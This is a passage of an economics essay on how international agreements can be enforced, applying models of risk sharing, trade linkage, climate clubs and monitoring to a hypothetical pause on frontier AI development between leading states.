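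At an outside income of about 5.27, the agreement can still support a transfer of 1.67. Above that income, no transfer of any size satisfies the constraint, so the agreement collapses suddenly instead of shrinking gradually to nothing. This happens because a smaller transfer reduces what the rich country gives up, but also what it would lose if the agreement ended. Governments that watched only the size of the transfer might not notice how close the agreement was to failing.

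Well-meant policy can produce an improvement of this kind. *Public versus Private Risk Sharing* (Krueger and Perri, 2010) studies households that insure each other privately. A household that breaks its contract loses access to private insurance and credit, though it can still save. The government also insures households by taxing high incomes more heavily than low ones. Households that have broken their private contracts still pay these taxes and are insured by them, so exclusion becomes less painful and private insurance shrinks.

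A similar policy has the same effect in the two-country example. Suppose a higher authority requires the rich country to give the poor one 0.2 every year, whether or not they share anything else. Incomes become 14.8 and 5.2. The voluntary transfer then falls from 3.49 to 3.05, so the two transfers total only 3.25. If the compulsory payment rises to 1.67, voluntary sharing stops. The payment has to exceed 3.49 before the countries share more than they did without it.

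Krueger and Perri test the idea in a more realistic setting, with a very large number of households facing income risk as large as that in American data. They measure how much public and private insurance each reduce variation in consumption. In their simulations, more progressive taxes always increase public insurance and reduce private insurance, and in some cases total insurance falls. Total insurance never falls in the standard model they use for comparison, in which some kinds of insurance do not exist and exclusion plays no role.

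The result depends on why private insurance was incomplete. It also covers only one effect of taxation, as Krueger and Perri acknowledge, and leaves out how taxes change work and saving. They cite two studies that estimate that Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, displaces a substantial amount of private insurance. But people may drop private cover for many reasons, so those estimates do not show that weaker punishment was the cause.

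The model also assumes that the government can always collect its taxes, but no authority can always collect taxes from states. The effect on exclusion still carries over. An AI agreement that gave every country the same access to beneficial AI, whether or not it had signed, might be generous and good for safety in other ways, but it would leave less to withdraw from a state that broke the rules.

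### Investment and the temptation to leave

In the models so far, countries have fixed incomes. Kehoe and Perri let countries invest in capital, such as factories and machines, which a country keeps if it defaults. Extra capital therefore improves the country's outside option, but it also produces more output for the country to consume if it stays in the agreement. Private investors ignore both effects on the enforcement constraint because each investor is too small to influence the government's decision.

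A tax on income from capital can correct this. Let R be the gross return on a unit of capital, meaning the unit itself plus its earnings after depreciation. Let c₀ and c₁ be the country's agreed consumption this year and next, and let x be what it would consume next year if it left then. U′ is the value of one more unit of consumption.

An investor who ignores the constraint invests until the sacrifice today equals the discounted return:

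U′(c₀) = βR × U′(c₁).

The best agreement requires a different condition:

U′(c₀) = βR × [U′(c₁) − v × U′(x)] / (1 − v).

Here v measures how tightly the enforcement constraint binds next year. It is 0 when the country has no wish to leave and rises towards 1 as the pressure to leave grows. Dividing by 1 − v raises the value of capital, because extra output makes staying more attractive. But extra output also makes leaving more attractive, so the term with U′(x) lowers the value of capital.

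With a tax at rate η on net earnings, the investor keeps 1 + (1 − η)(R − 1) per unit of capital. The tax that makes the investor's condition match the agreement's is then

η = [R / (R − 1)] × [v / (1 − v)] × [U′(x) / U′(c₁) − 1].

The sign of η depends on the last bracket. If the country would consume less just after leaving than under the agreement, an extra unit is worth more outside than inside, so investment strengthens the temptation to leave and η is positive, a tax. If the country would consume more just after leaving, η is negative and the government should subsidise investment. If the constraint does not bind, v is 0 and no correction is necessary.

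This derivation departs from the 2002 draft on one point. In a proof, Kehoe and Perri say that the value of leaving falls when capital rises. This looks like a slip, because they define that value as the best a closed economy can do with the capital it has, and more capital cannot lower it. The draft's conclusion that debt limits alone cannot produce the best agreement still holds, unless the two effects happen to cancel. But the policy needed to correct the problem could be either a tax or a subsidy. In the abstract of the 2003 version, Kehoe and Perri mention only a tax, which they say makes private agents take account of "a subtle externality".

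In the worked example, investment should be subsidised. In a good year the country consumes 11.51 if it stays and 15 if it leaves, so an extra unit of consumption is worth more inside the agreement. The value of v is 0.46, the same as the repayment tax, because both reflect how much extra consumption the tempted country needs to stay. If these figures still held after a little capital was added, investors would have to receive about 20 per cent more than the gross return R. If the country instead consumed only 10 after leaving, they would have to receive about 13 per cent less than R.

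A country that walks away from its debts would consume less at first only if it built more capital at home than the agreement would have placed there. When the constraint binds, leaving and staying are about equally attractive overall, so a country that consumes less at first must expect to be better off later, which requires the extra capital. This could happen if the agreement sent new investment abroad, where it will soon be more productive, because a country on its own can save only at home. A state that left a pause agreement to build data centres would resemble this case, although capital in the model produces only ordinary goods.

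*Underinvestment and Capital Misallocation Under Sovereign Risk* (2023) examines a related model in which the price of a government's debt depends on how likely the government is to default. Private investors ignore their effect on that price, so they invest too little overall and too much in industries that do not export. This is a reason to encourage investment.

Who invests also matters. *Endogenous incomplete markets, enforcement constraints, and intermediation* (Ábrahám and Cárceles-Poveda, 2006) adds financial firms that own the capital and raise money by selling claims on its future output. Most of the paper concerns households within one economy. A household that defaults loses its assets but keeps its wages, which rise with the economy's total capital, so default becomes more attractive as capital grows.

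Ábrahám and Cárceles-Poveda then apply the idea to Kehoe and Perri's two countries. Financial firms that sell claims internationally value future output at the market price, which reflects how much the least constrained buyers want it. That price already includes the benefit that a citizen investing at home overlooks. The firms' only remaining error is to ignore that extra capital improves the outside option. The correction therefore always restrains capital, and Ábrahám and Cárceles-Poveda impose it as a cap on how much capital the firms may hold.

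Frontier AI developers raise much of their money from large investors and international markets, so the version with financial firms may describe them better than the one in which citizens invest at home. That version would support limiting or taxing investment that makes a country less dependent on the agreement. But both models' results concern total capital, not particular types such as chip factories. Justifying a tax on compute alone would require a further argument that compute benefits a country more outside the agreement than inside it.

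A corrective tax also works only if the government keeps levying it at the agreed rate. Gopinath and co-authors study a government that wants the best for its citizens but cannot commit itself to future taxes on foreign capital. Its policy discourages investment, more so in recessions than in booms. In Kehoe and Perri's game, only the same threat of autarky sustains the capital tax.

### When governments can hide what they do

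In Kehoe and Perri's model, governments observe each other's policies perfectly. *On the optimal design of a Financial Stability Fund* (Ábrahám, Carceles-Poveda and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption in a model of a lending fund for countries such as those in the euro area. A government can work to reduce its future spending needs, for example through unpopular reforms. The fund observes those later spending needs but not the government's effort, so it cannot be sure whether high needs result from low effort or bad luck.

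The fund's contract has to satisfy several conditions. The country must always prefer staying to leaving. At every point, the fund must expect not to lose money from then on, so that temporary help cannot turn into a permanent subsidy. And the country must find it worthwhile to make the effort. To encourage effort, the fund improves a country's future terms when its spending falls, since low spending is a sign of effort. This weakens the insurance, because a country that is merely unlucky receives worse terms too.

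Ábrahám and colleagues show that markets could produce the same result with borrowing limits and taxes on financial assets. The limits keep the country from wanting to leave. The taxes make its private incentive to reduce risk match the benefit to everyone. They accept that such taxes may be hard to implement in a competitive market, which they see as an argument for a fund that writes the contract directly.

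They estimate the benefits by simulation, using data for Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain from 1980 to 2015. Compared with ordinary government debt, on which a country can default, the fund is worth as much as a permanent 7 to 10 per cent rise in consumption. When a country starts with low productivity, at least 95 per cent of the gain comes from being able to borrow more and from payments that vary with circumstances, and little comes from better incentives for reform.

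Ábrahám and colleagues note that these gains would be smaller if countries in the comparison case could renegotiate their existing debts instead of simply defaulting. No such fund exists, so the figures are estimates of what the contract would achieve if governments behaved as the model assumes.

An AI agreement has the same problem when a company exceeds the limit on training runs and other states cannot tell how hard its government tried to stop it. The agreement could follow the fund's approach and tie payments or access to chips to results that inspectors can check. This approach works for government spending because the figures arrive every year and a bad one does limited damage, but a secret training run may produce no sign until it has succeeded.

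### Assumptions that matter for AI

**Each state must see what the others do.** A country in the worked example knows at once if a payment fails to arrive. What a state provides under a pause agreement is restraint, which is much harder to observe. Suppose, then, that the other country notices a breach before the next payment only with some probability, and otherwise pays as agreed. With β at 0.5, a detection rate of 80 per cent reduces the largest transfer from 3.49 to about 1.9. At 60 per cent or less, no transfer survives. (This extension does not appear in Kehoe and Perri.)

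**The relationship must continue.** In a known last year, threats about the future don't work, so a country with 15 would refuse to pay. Its partner would foresee this and refuse the year before, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation in every earlier year. An uncertain end does less damage but still lowers the effective discount factor. If governments give next year a weight of 0.9 and expect the relationship to have a 65 per cent chance of surviving each year, the effective factor is 0.585, just enough for equal sharing. If the chance is 37 per cent, sharing stops. Governments that expect frontier AI to upset the balance of power within a few years may behave as if the end were close.

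**Exclusion must hurt the country that is tempted to leave.** The two countries in the example take turns at being rich, so each will soon need the other. If one had 15 every year and the other 5, the richer country would gain nothing from sharing and would never pay. A state that expects a lasting lead in AI is in a similar position unless it depends on others for something else, such as chips or export markets. Its dependence on foreign chips may weaken if it builds its own chip industry.

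**A country that defaults must still need the agreement later.** In Kehoe and Perri's model, a defaulting country still has bad years to come, but a successful AI breakout might leave a state so powerful that exclusion no longer mattered. Suppose that a country which breaks the agreement in a good year has some chance of never having a bad year again and receiving 15 forever. If β is 0.5, a chance of about 5 per cent is enough to make every possible agreement fail. Even if β is 0.9, about 22 per cent is enough.

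These percentages come from invented incomes and do not estimate the actual odds of a successful breakout. They do show that when the only penalty is the loss of future cooperation, an agreement holds only if the chance of such a breach is small. If governments believe the chance is larger, an agreement needs a way to stop a breakout while it is under way.

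## Linking trade to another agreement

In the risk-sharing models, an offender loses only the benefits of the agreement it broke. Other states could also withdraw something unrelated, such as low tariffs on its exports. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this an external penalty because it adds a loss that was not part of the original problem. Resuming AI development after a rival's breakout would be an internal penalty, since racing was always an option for each country.

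*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) follows the economist Giovanni Maggi in distinguishing two kinds of linkage. Enforcement linkage punishes a member's violation in one field with sanctions in another, while participation linkage uses sanctions to make countries join an agreement. Most of the theory concerns enforcement, but the best-known simulations, of climate policy, concern participation.

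### Slack

Suppose two countries have a trade agreement and an AI agreement, each worth 2 a year to each country. With a discount factor of 0.8, losing 2 a year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing 8 today, because 2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 8. Breaking the AI agreement brings a one-time gain of 12, which is more than 8, so the AI agreement fails on its own.

Raising tariffs brings a one-time gain of only 3 before the other country responds. The trade agreement's future value exceeds that gain by 5, so the agreement holds. Economists call this difference slack.

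The two governments can use the slack by agreeing that a breach of either agreement ends both. A country that breaks one then has no reason to keep the other, so it would break both. It would gain 15 but lose 16, so neither country wants to do this and both agreements hold.

If the temptation to raise tariffs is 5, the trade agreement still holds on its own, but its slack of 3 doesn't cover the AI agreement's shortfall of 4. A country that breaks both agreements gains 17 and loses 16, so the linked agreement fails, and the countries lose trade cooperation that would have survived without the link.

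| Agreement | One-time gain from breach | Future loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 12 | 8 | Fails |
| Trade alone, temptation of 3 | 3 | 8 | Holds, with slack of 5 |
| AI linked to that trade agreement | 15 | 16 | Both hold |
| Trade alone, temptation of 5 | 5 | 8 | Holds, with slack of 3 |
| AI linked to that trade agreement | 17 | 16 | Both fail |

Even the successful link would fail if governments became slightly less confident that the relationship would last, lowering the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.76. The trade agreement alone, with its temptation of 3, would survive at any discount factor above 0.6.

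There are good reasons to expect more slack in trade than in AI. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, points out that countries can deny tariff cuts to an offender, which gains nothing directly from the cuts that others give each other. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, add that trade takes place between pairs of countries, so each can answer the other's tariff directly. But governments may already have used the slack to cut tariffs further, which Limão treats as the normal case because countries have not reached full cooperation on trade.

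### When a link adds enforcement and when it only moves it

Limão studies two identical countries that each tax imports and a polluting industry. Without an agreement, both set tariffs too high and pollution taxes too low, because neither counts the harm to the other. Limão compares a rule that lets countries retaliate only in the policy that was breached with one that lets them retaliate in both.

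Linking the agreements never makes governments worse off if they can choose their terms again afterward, because they can still enforce whatever they could enforce before. They could therefore avoid the failure in the last row of the table by dropping the AI agreement and keeping the trade agreement, or by softening the terms of either one.

Softening the trade terms works surprisingly well. Suppose the two countries allow each other tariffs at a fifth of the level each would choose without any agreement. If supply and demand are straight lines, as in Limão's model, this lowers the value of the trade agreement by only 4 per cent, from 8 to 7.68. It lowers the temptation to break the agreement by 36 per cent, from 5 to 3.2. Breaking both agreements then gains 15.2 and loses 15.68, so the link holds. (These figures apply the shape of Limão's model to the example and do not appear in the paper.)

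Limão calls this a reallocation of enforcement, in which the countries get more cooperation on the issue that is harder to enforce and accept less on the easier one. In the model, this always happens when one policy is easier to enforce and neither affects the other's value. Both countries may gain overall, but consumers pay more for imports, and governments rarely compensate them. Opponents of linkage at the WTO fear this outcome.

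Reallocation also works only if the agreements differ. In a 1990 study of firms that collude in several markets, Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed that linking identical, unrelated markets does not help sustain collusion. Two AI agreements that each had a temptation of 12 and a loss of 8 would still fail if linked, because the combined temptation of 24 would exceed the combined loss of 16.

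Linking two agreements can create enforcement that neither had alone. In Limão's model, this happens when a higher tariff makes a higher pollution tax more worthwhile. A country that has raised its tariffs then gains less from also cutting its pollution tax, so it gains less from breaking both agreements together than the sum of what it would gain from breaking each alone. This requires pollution that crosses borders, governments that care enough about it, and weak lobbies for the industries that compete with imports. In Ederington (2002), *Trade and Domestic Policy Linkage in International Agreements*, pollution stays within the country that produces it, and according to Conconi, the link brings no benefit if the punishment is a permanent return to non-cooperation.

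*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 1999) derives a related result from governments' preferences. If two issues are substitutes, a government that has lost cooperation on one suffers more from losing it on the other, so linking them strengthens enforcement. If they are complements, linking weakens enforcement, and governments may do better to give each issue to a separate independent agency.

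A breakout in frontier AI could make losing trade hurt a country less or more. If it reduced the harm from 8 to 6, breaking both agreements in the first example would gain the country 15 and lose it only 14, so the link would not deter it. If the country needed foreign chips or customers to profit from its lead, losing trade would hurt it more. This is an inference from models of pollution and ordinary policy issues, but it suggests that a trade penalty should fall on goods the offender would still need after a breakout.

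### Will the other states carry out the threat?

In theory, a large importer can gain from a moderate tariff, because buying less pushes down the price foreign sellers receive. In Limão's model, the most profitable tariff equals one divided by the responsiveness of foreign supply. If foreign sellers supply 5 per cent more when the price rises by 1 per cent, that tariff is 20 per cent. The threat to impose it is credible, because the importer would choose it anyway without an agreement. A much higher tariff, or an embargo, costs the importer more than it gains.

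Small countries cannot push down world prices in this way, so imposing even a moderate tariff usually hurts them. *Size Inequality, Coordination Externalities, and International Trade Agreements* finds that small countries individually have limited power to enforce large countries' trade promises, although they could enforce them as a group. The agreement becomes fairer and more efficient if countries exchange bonds before they trade, while fines after a breach do not solve the problem on their own. An AI agreement could copy the bonds by holding a deposit from each member outside that member's territory, so that other states would not have to collect a penalty from an offender that refused to pay.

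As in the risk-sharing models, both sides would gain by settling after a breach. Suppose AI cooperation never returns but the countries expect to settle their trade dispute eventually. In the example with a temptation of 15, the suspension of trade has to last ten years to deter the breach. If governments expect it to last only three years, the total loss is about 11.9, which is too small to deter the breach.

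Limão argues that allowing for such settlements would usually reduce cooperation with or without a link, so it would not change which arrangement works better. This is reasonable for comparing two sets of rules, but a government that relies on the threat to prevent a breakout also needs to know whether the remaining penalty is large enough. A link to trade makes an early settlement more tempting, since exporters on both sides will press for one.

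**Retaliation by the target.** In 1997, Scott Barrett became the first to model trade sanctions as a way to make countries join an environmental treaty. According to Conconi, he took the sanctions as given and did not examine whether governments would choose to impose them. Nordhaus similarly assumes, in his climate club proposal, that countries outside the club have agreed in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg object that such a promise is not credible, because a country refrains from imposing tariffs only if it expects others to do the same.

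Their own model compares tariffs with and without retaliation. Each country decides whether to contribute to a shared good, and those that contribute join a group that imposes tariffs on outsiders. If outsiders may not retaliate, tariffs can sometimes make joining the best choice whatever other countries do. If outsiders may retaliate, tariffs cannot do this. Either nobody joins, or there are two stable outcomes, one in which everybody joins and one in which nobody does. When there are two stable outcomes, a country is better off joining only if more than half of the others have joined.

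Barrett and Dannenberg tested how people handle this problem with 600 students in Germany. In groups of five, each student could keep 5 tokens or contribute them to give every member, including the contributor, 2 tokens. Free trade between two members gave each 3 tokens in one version of the game and 1 in the other. If the group linked trade to contributions, contributors and non-contributors lost the trade tokens they would have earned from each other.

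When trade was worth 3 tokens, a student did better by contributing if at least three of the other four did, but when it was worth 1, all four had to contribute. Divided groups did badly. With trade worth 3 tokens, three contributors earned 12 tokens each and two holdouts earned 14 each, whereas all five would have earned 17 each by trading freely and contributing nothing.

Barrett and Dannenberg also varied how the groups decided to link. In some groups, one student's vote was enough. When trade gains were low, all 20 of these groups tried linking, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. Groups under this rule rarely recovered from a failure. In other groups, linking required four votes out of five and bound those who had voted for it. Three-quarters of these groups tried it and succeeded, though many took longer to start.

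The students played for small sums and never saw the words "trade" or "public good", so the experiment is evidence about coordination but only weak evidence about governments. It supports a common treaty rule, under which an agreement takes effect only after enough countries have joined. For frontier AI, which states joined would matter more than how many. A rule that required both the United States and China to join would protect smaller members from starting a trade dispute with a leading state that had stayed out.

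### Simulations of climate clubs

Economists have quantified this kind of link in climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but receives only a share of the benefit. In a simple version of Nordhaus's model, a country with a tenth of world output will accept only a tenth of the globally efficient carbon price. With countries of realistic sizes, the average price is about 12 per cent of the efficient level.

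Nordhaus finds that agreements without penalties improve little on this. Stable groups contain two or three countries. As more join, the members agree on a higher carbon price, which makes leaving more attractive.

Nordhaus's climate club adds a tariff. Each member promises a minimum carbon price, through a tax or tradable permits, and charges the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not the goods are polluting. Nordhaus chooses the carbon price and the tariff, then uses a model with 15 regions to find which would join. A relatively low tariff produces high participation as long as the carbon price is no more than about $50 per ton. *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) later summarized the result as all 15 regions joining when the tariff is above 10 per cent and the carbon price is at most $25.

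Participation falls when the club demands more. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) reports a lecture in which Nordhaus said that most regions would join at a price of $25 or $50. At $75 to $100, the highest participation rate would be only about half as large, because joining would cost much more than the tariffs.

Bourany looks for the best club by choosing its members, carbon tax and tariff together. Countries may leave individually or in groups. The best club has a tax of $110 per ton and a 50 per cent tariff on goods from outside the club. It includes every country except Russia, some other former Soviet states, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. If countries could not free-ride, the best tax would be $130 per ton.

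No tariff can close this gap, because the most a tariff can do is take away a country's gains from trade, and those gains are limited. Bourany finds that some developing countries in Asia and Africa would refuse a high carbon tax whatever the tariff, so the club lowers the tax to keep them. The oil and gas exporters would join only if the tax were very low, because they would lose a great deal from a carbon tax and they trade relatively little in other goods.

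The strength of a trade penalty depends heavily on which goods it covers. A tariff based only on the carbon in imports would need a carbon price of about $1,250 per ton to replace the 50 per cent tariff, because most goods contain little carbon. Adding tariffs on oil and gas allows the club to include every country at the efficient tax, because these tariffs threaten what the exporters care about most. For AI, this suggests that a penalty on something the state depends on could be strong even if it covered a small part of trade.

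Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, examines what a small group of countries could achieve without waiting for a global agreement. Countries that join the first tier choose their carbon prices together. All other countries must adopt at least a fixed fraction of the first tier's average price or face tariffs. The first tier sets this fraction as high as it can without provoking a trade war.

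Iverson finds that a first tier of only the United States and the European Union would be stable. It would set a carbon price at 60 per cent of the global damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, and the rest of the world would have to set a price 43 per cent as high. Worldwide emission cuts would reach 32 per cent of the efficient level, compared with 7 per cent if every country acted alone and 9 per cent if the same two formed an ordinary club that attracted no one else. The first tier is willing to do more because raising its own price also raises the price everywhere else.

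The 43 per cent figure depends on Iverson's assumption about retaliation. In the model, other countries would retaliate above a threshold that rises with the economic weight of the first tier. If the true threshold were lower, the first tier could demand less.

### Large clubs and small outsiders

The clubs in these simulations succeed in large part because they are much bigger than whoever is deciding whether to stay out. In Nordhaus's club, a region that leaves a nearly universal agreement faces tariffs in most of its markets and does not retaliate. Bourany's main result also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. When outsiders retaliate together, countries have more reason to leave a club with high taxes and moderate tariffs. A large enough club can still bring everyone in by threatening a trade war, but this result depends even more on the club's size.

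Iverson's club has only two members, but their markets are huge. Each second-tier country decides separately and faces both members at once. It is less certain that tariffs can hold the first tier together. If one member is too large to punish and the two therefore fail to cooperate, worldwide cuts fall from 32 to 16 per cent of the efficient level.

Iverson also discusses two studies that concern the largest economies. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2024) find that a climate club could achieve 68 per cent of the efficient emission cuts, but assume that the United States, the European Union and China are already committed to it. Böhringer and Rutherford (2017) ask whether China and the European Union could use trade sanctions to force the United States back into the Paris climate agreement, and conclude that the United States may be too big to punish.

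### The two leading AI states

The United States and China are the leading states in frontier AI and also the two largest trading countries. If one broke an AI agreement, the other would be threatening trade penalties against a country that could retaliate with similar force, unlike a large club threatening a small outsider. It would also need help from states that themselves depend on the offender's market.

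The threat can still work. In Bourany's simulation, China is among the countries that would accept a $110 carbon tax because they have enough to lose from tariffs, and the United States also joins. Two equal countries can also deter each other in the pooled example, but only while trade between them is valuable, and existing tariffs reduce its value. Suppose that, for unrelated reasons, both countries already charge 70 per cent of the tariffs they would choose without an agreement. With straight-line supply and demand and an original temptation of 3, the slack falls from 5 to about 3.8, just below the 4 that the AI agreement needs.

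The gain from a breach is a greater problem. A country that leaves a climate agreement saves, at most, what it would have spent on cutting emissions. A country that wins a race to advanced AI might gain power over its rivals, and nobody knows how much that would be worth. In Gan's example, strategic control is worth 4 and the temptation to break out is 0.7. With the other values unchanged, Gan's formula gives a temptation of 2.1 if control is worth 8 and 4.9 if it is worth 16. The loss from a tariff is the same in all three cases.

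The pooled example has the same limit, since trade slack of 5 lets the link support an AI temptation of at most 13. If the temptation were 24, twice the original figure, the countries would need the slack from four such trade agreements. They could add finance, investment or scientific exchange to the pool, but each addition would put another working agreement at risk.

Paola Conconi and Carlo Perroni reached a similar result in 2002 when they asked whether countries should have to cooperate on the environment to cooperate on trade. In Conconi's summary, such a rule is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small relative to trade. When compliance is expensive and countries gain little from an agreement they have not joined, the rule can make staying out of both agreements attractive to a country. An AI agreement could fit this description if a government expected to lose a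 lot by accepting restraint and doubted that other countries' restraint would make it safer.

Secrecy weakens the link further, because a country that breaks the AI agreement in secret can go on trading normally. In the pooled example, it gains 12 from AI but forgoes the 3 it could have gained from tariffs. Assuming the other country discovers the breach within a year or not at all, the offender loses 16 if caught, so it gains on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 75 per cent. An open breach never benefits the offender. Linking the AI agreement to trade therefore helps most when inspection already works.

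The case for a trade link is stronger if governments expect an AI lead to be modest or temporary, because the loss of trade might then outweigh the gain from breaking the agreement. The case is also stronger for countries that do not lead in AI but could host large data centres or sell chips to a state under restriction. If the United States and China both belonged to the club, these countries would face roughly the imbalance that the climate models assume. The two leading states could ask less of these countries than of themselves, as Iverson's first tier does, to give them less reason to retaliate or stay out.

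## Models and experiments on AI races and pauses

A trade penalty deters a secret breakout only if inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding it. Gan's model, the source of the payoffs used so far, also includes the cost of inspection and determines whether the two countries would pay it. Their decision changes during a pause, even if both comply.

### The leader's head start

In the model, the leader has just built an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering, and the follower is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, picking up what the leader has already learned. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. The follower's own research is about as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute.

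If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the follower gets closer, so the follower covers the last stretch mostly by itself. For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed, the time needed to catch up is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. The full calibration, in which research speeds up over time, uses the 12-month catch-up time mentioned earlier.

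A leader that pauses alone loses its lead if it pauses for longer than the follower needs to catch up. If both countries pause, the gap in AI capabilities stays the same, but both keep buying chips, so a follower that breaks out later starts with the same capabilities and more compute. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Comparing the two countries' models would not reveal this change.

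### What the countries will pay for monitoring

Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout, in findings per month. Let w be the number of months from the start of the breakout to the last date on which a response would still work. The chance of a timely discovery is then 1 − e^(−mw). After a timely discovery the other country resumes development, and the offender gets the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the offender gets 3.2. Compliance is worth 2.5, so deterrence requires

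e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5, which means m ≥ 0.383 / w.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m whether or not anyone cheats. A country joins only if its payoff of 2.5 − 27m is at least the 1.0 it would get from a race, so m cannot exceed 0.0556.

At the start of the pause, 0.0319 findings a month are enough to deter a breakout. This rate gives inspectors only a 32 per cent chance of discovering one in time, which is enough because an offender loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if not. As the window for discovery shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance, so inspection costs more.

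| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The deterrence and participation limits meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the countries would rather race than accept what deterrence requires. Gan calls this time limit the agreement's clock. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's draft Plan A has a five-year pause.

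Deterrence of this kind leaves little protection if it fails. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even at the start of the pause, with the most monitoring both countries would pay for, it would succeed about 51 per cent of the time. (The 51 per cent follows from the formula above and does not appear in the paper.)

### What moves the date

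Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period in which cooperation is supportable to month 31.8. The two limits still haven't met by then, but so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If the cost doubled, the countries would never begin cooperating.

The date comes earlier if the other country reacts slowly. It moves to month 14.8 if that country needs one month to restart its programme after a discovery, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. Waiting for a tribunal's ruling would have the same effect.

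Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and letting inspectors verify it, can also make the agreement last longer. In Gan's simulations, this reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32 per cent. In the example, that reduction lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of compliance from 2.5 to 2.6. Breakout becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so cooperation lasts through month 25.5.

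These dates all come from illustrative calibrations. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from diffusion. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost. The result that a clock exists is more robust than any of the dates, but it depends on compute continuing to grow while payoffs and monitoring costs stay fixed.

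The agreement is much harder when the follower is more evenly matched with the leader. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and cooperation can start at half the baseline cost but not at the full baseline cost. Between countries of equal capability, any secret advance puts the offender ahead at once, so cooperation depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If it is six months, no agreement is possible.

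That overtaking matters is also an assumption. In the calibration, a follower that broke out on the first day while the leader waited the full 36 months would overtake the leader's paused systems, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. A breakout is decisive in this example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before its rival catches up.

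Greater danger can also weaken the threat that sustains cooperation. The game's risks are milder than those in Gan's simulations, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time and a 36-month mutual pause does so 2.3 per cent of the time. With those figures, the leader would not respond to a breakout by racing, because racing would be too dangerous. Its threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A trade penalty might deter a breakout before then, since imposing it does not require anyone to resume dangerous development.

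### Adding a trade penalty

Gan's only punishment is the return to racing. Suppose instead that the other country also imposes trade restrictions, and that these lower the offender's payoff by L if inspectors discover the breakout in time. The offender then gets 1.0 − L, and deterrence requires

m ≥ (1 / w) × ln[(2.2 + L) / (1.5 + L)].

The paper does not include this extension. The limit on what countries will pay stays the same, because neither country suffers the penalty while both comply.

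| Trade penalty after timely discovery | Chance of timely discovery needed | Shortest workable window (months) | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 6.53 | about 20.5 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 5.40 | about 25.6 |
| 1.0 | 22% | 4.44 | about 30.6 |

The last column interpolates between the windows Gan reports. A penalty of 0.5 helps the agreement about as much as matched safety research. But 0.5 is very large in this example, where everything a country values apart from strategic control is worth 1. A trade penalty that destroyed a tenth of that value would add less than two months to the window. Penalties matter more when monitoring is expensive. If monitoring costs twice as much as in the baseline, a penalty of about 0.27 is enough for the agreement to begin.

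Countries that rely on the trade penalty can monitor less and still deter a breakout, but if they do, a government that breaks out anyway is more likely to succeed. With a penalty of 1 and the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, the chance of success rises from 68 to 78 per cent. Governments might do better to keep the monitoring and treat the trade penalty as a reserve.

A trade penalty would be a much stronger deterrent if the offender still suffered it after a successful breakout. If the offender lost 0.5 whether or not inspectors discovered the breakout in time, inspectors would need only a 9 per cent chance of doing so. But a successful offender in this model has all of the strategic control. The other country would have to keep up an expensive trade conflict with a stronger state, which might be able to end the conflict on its own terms. The other country might also not learn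 of the breakout until the offender used its lead. If a successful offender suffered only a tenth of the 0.5, the shortest workable window would fall only slightly, from 5.40 to 5.07 months.

A tariff therefore deters mainly when inspectors detect a breakout in time, and in those cases the threat that others will resume development already provides much of the deterrence. A chip ban that slowed the breakout would also give inspectors more time to detect it.

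### Compute growth and the outside option

In Kehoe and Perri's risk-sharing model, extra capital raises what a country can consume after it leaves the agreement. Compute seems to play a similar part in a pause. It raises the chance that a breakout succeeds by shortening the time others have to respond, though it does not change the payoff from success. In both cases, a firm that invests for ordinary commercial reasons has no reason to consider how its investment affects its government's temptation to cheat. The parallel is an inference, since neither paper discusses the other's subject.

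The parallel is also imperfect because extra capital makes staying in the risk-sharing agreement more attractive too, so the right policy could be a subsidy. In Gan's example, compute growth adds nothing to the value of compliance. That assumption would give the missing reason to tax compute in particular, because a pause restricts the use that makes large chip clusters most valuable to a country that leaves. But real chips also serve customers and run safety research, so the example probably understates what a compliant country would lose by giving them up.

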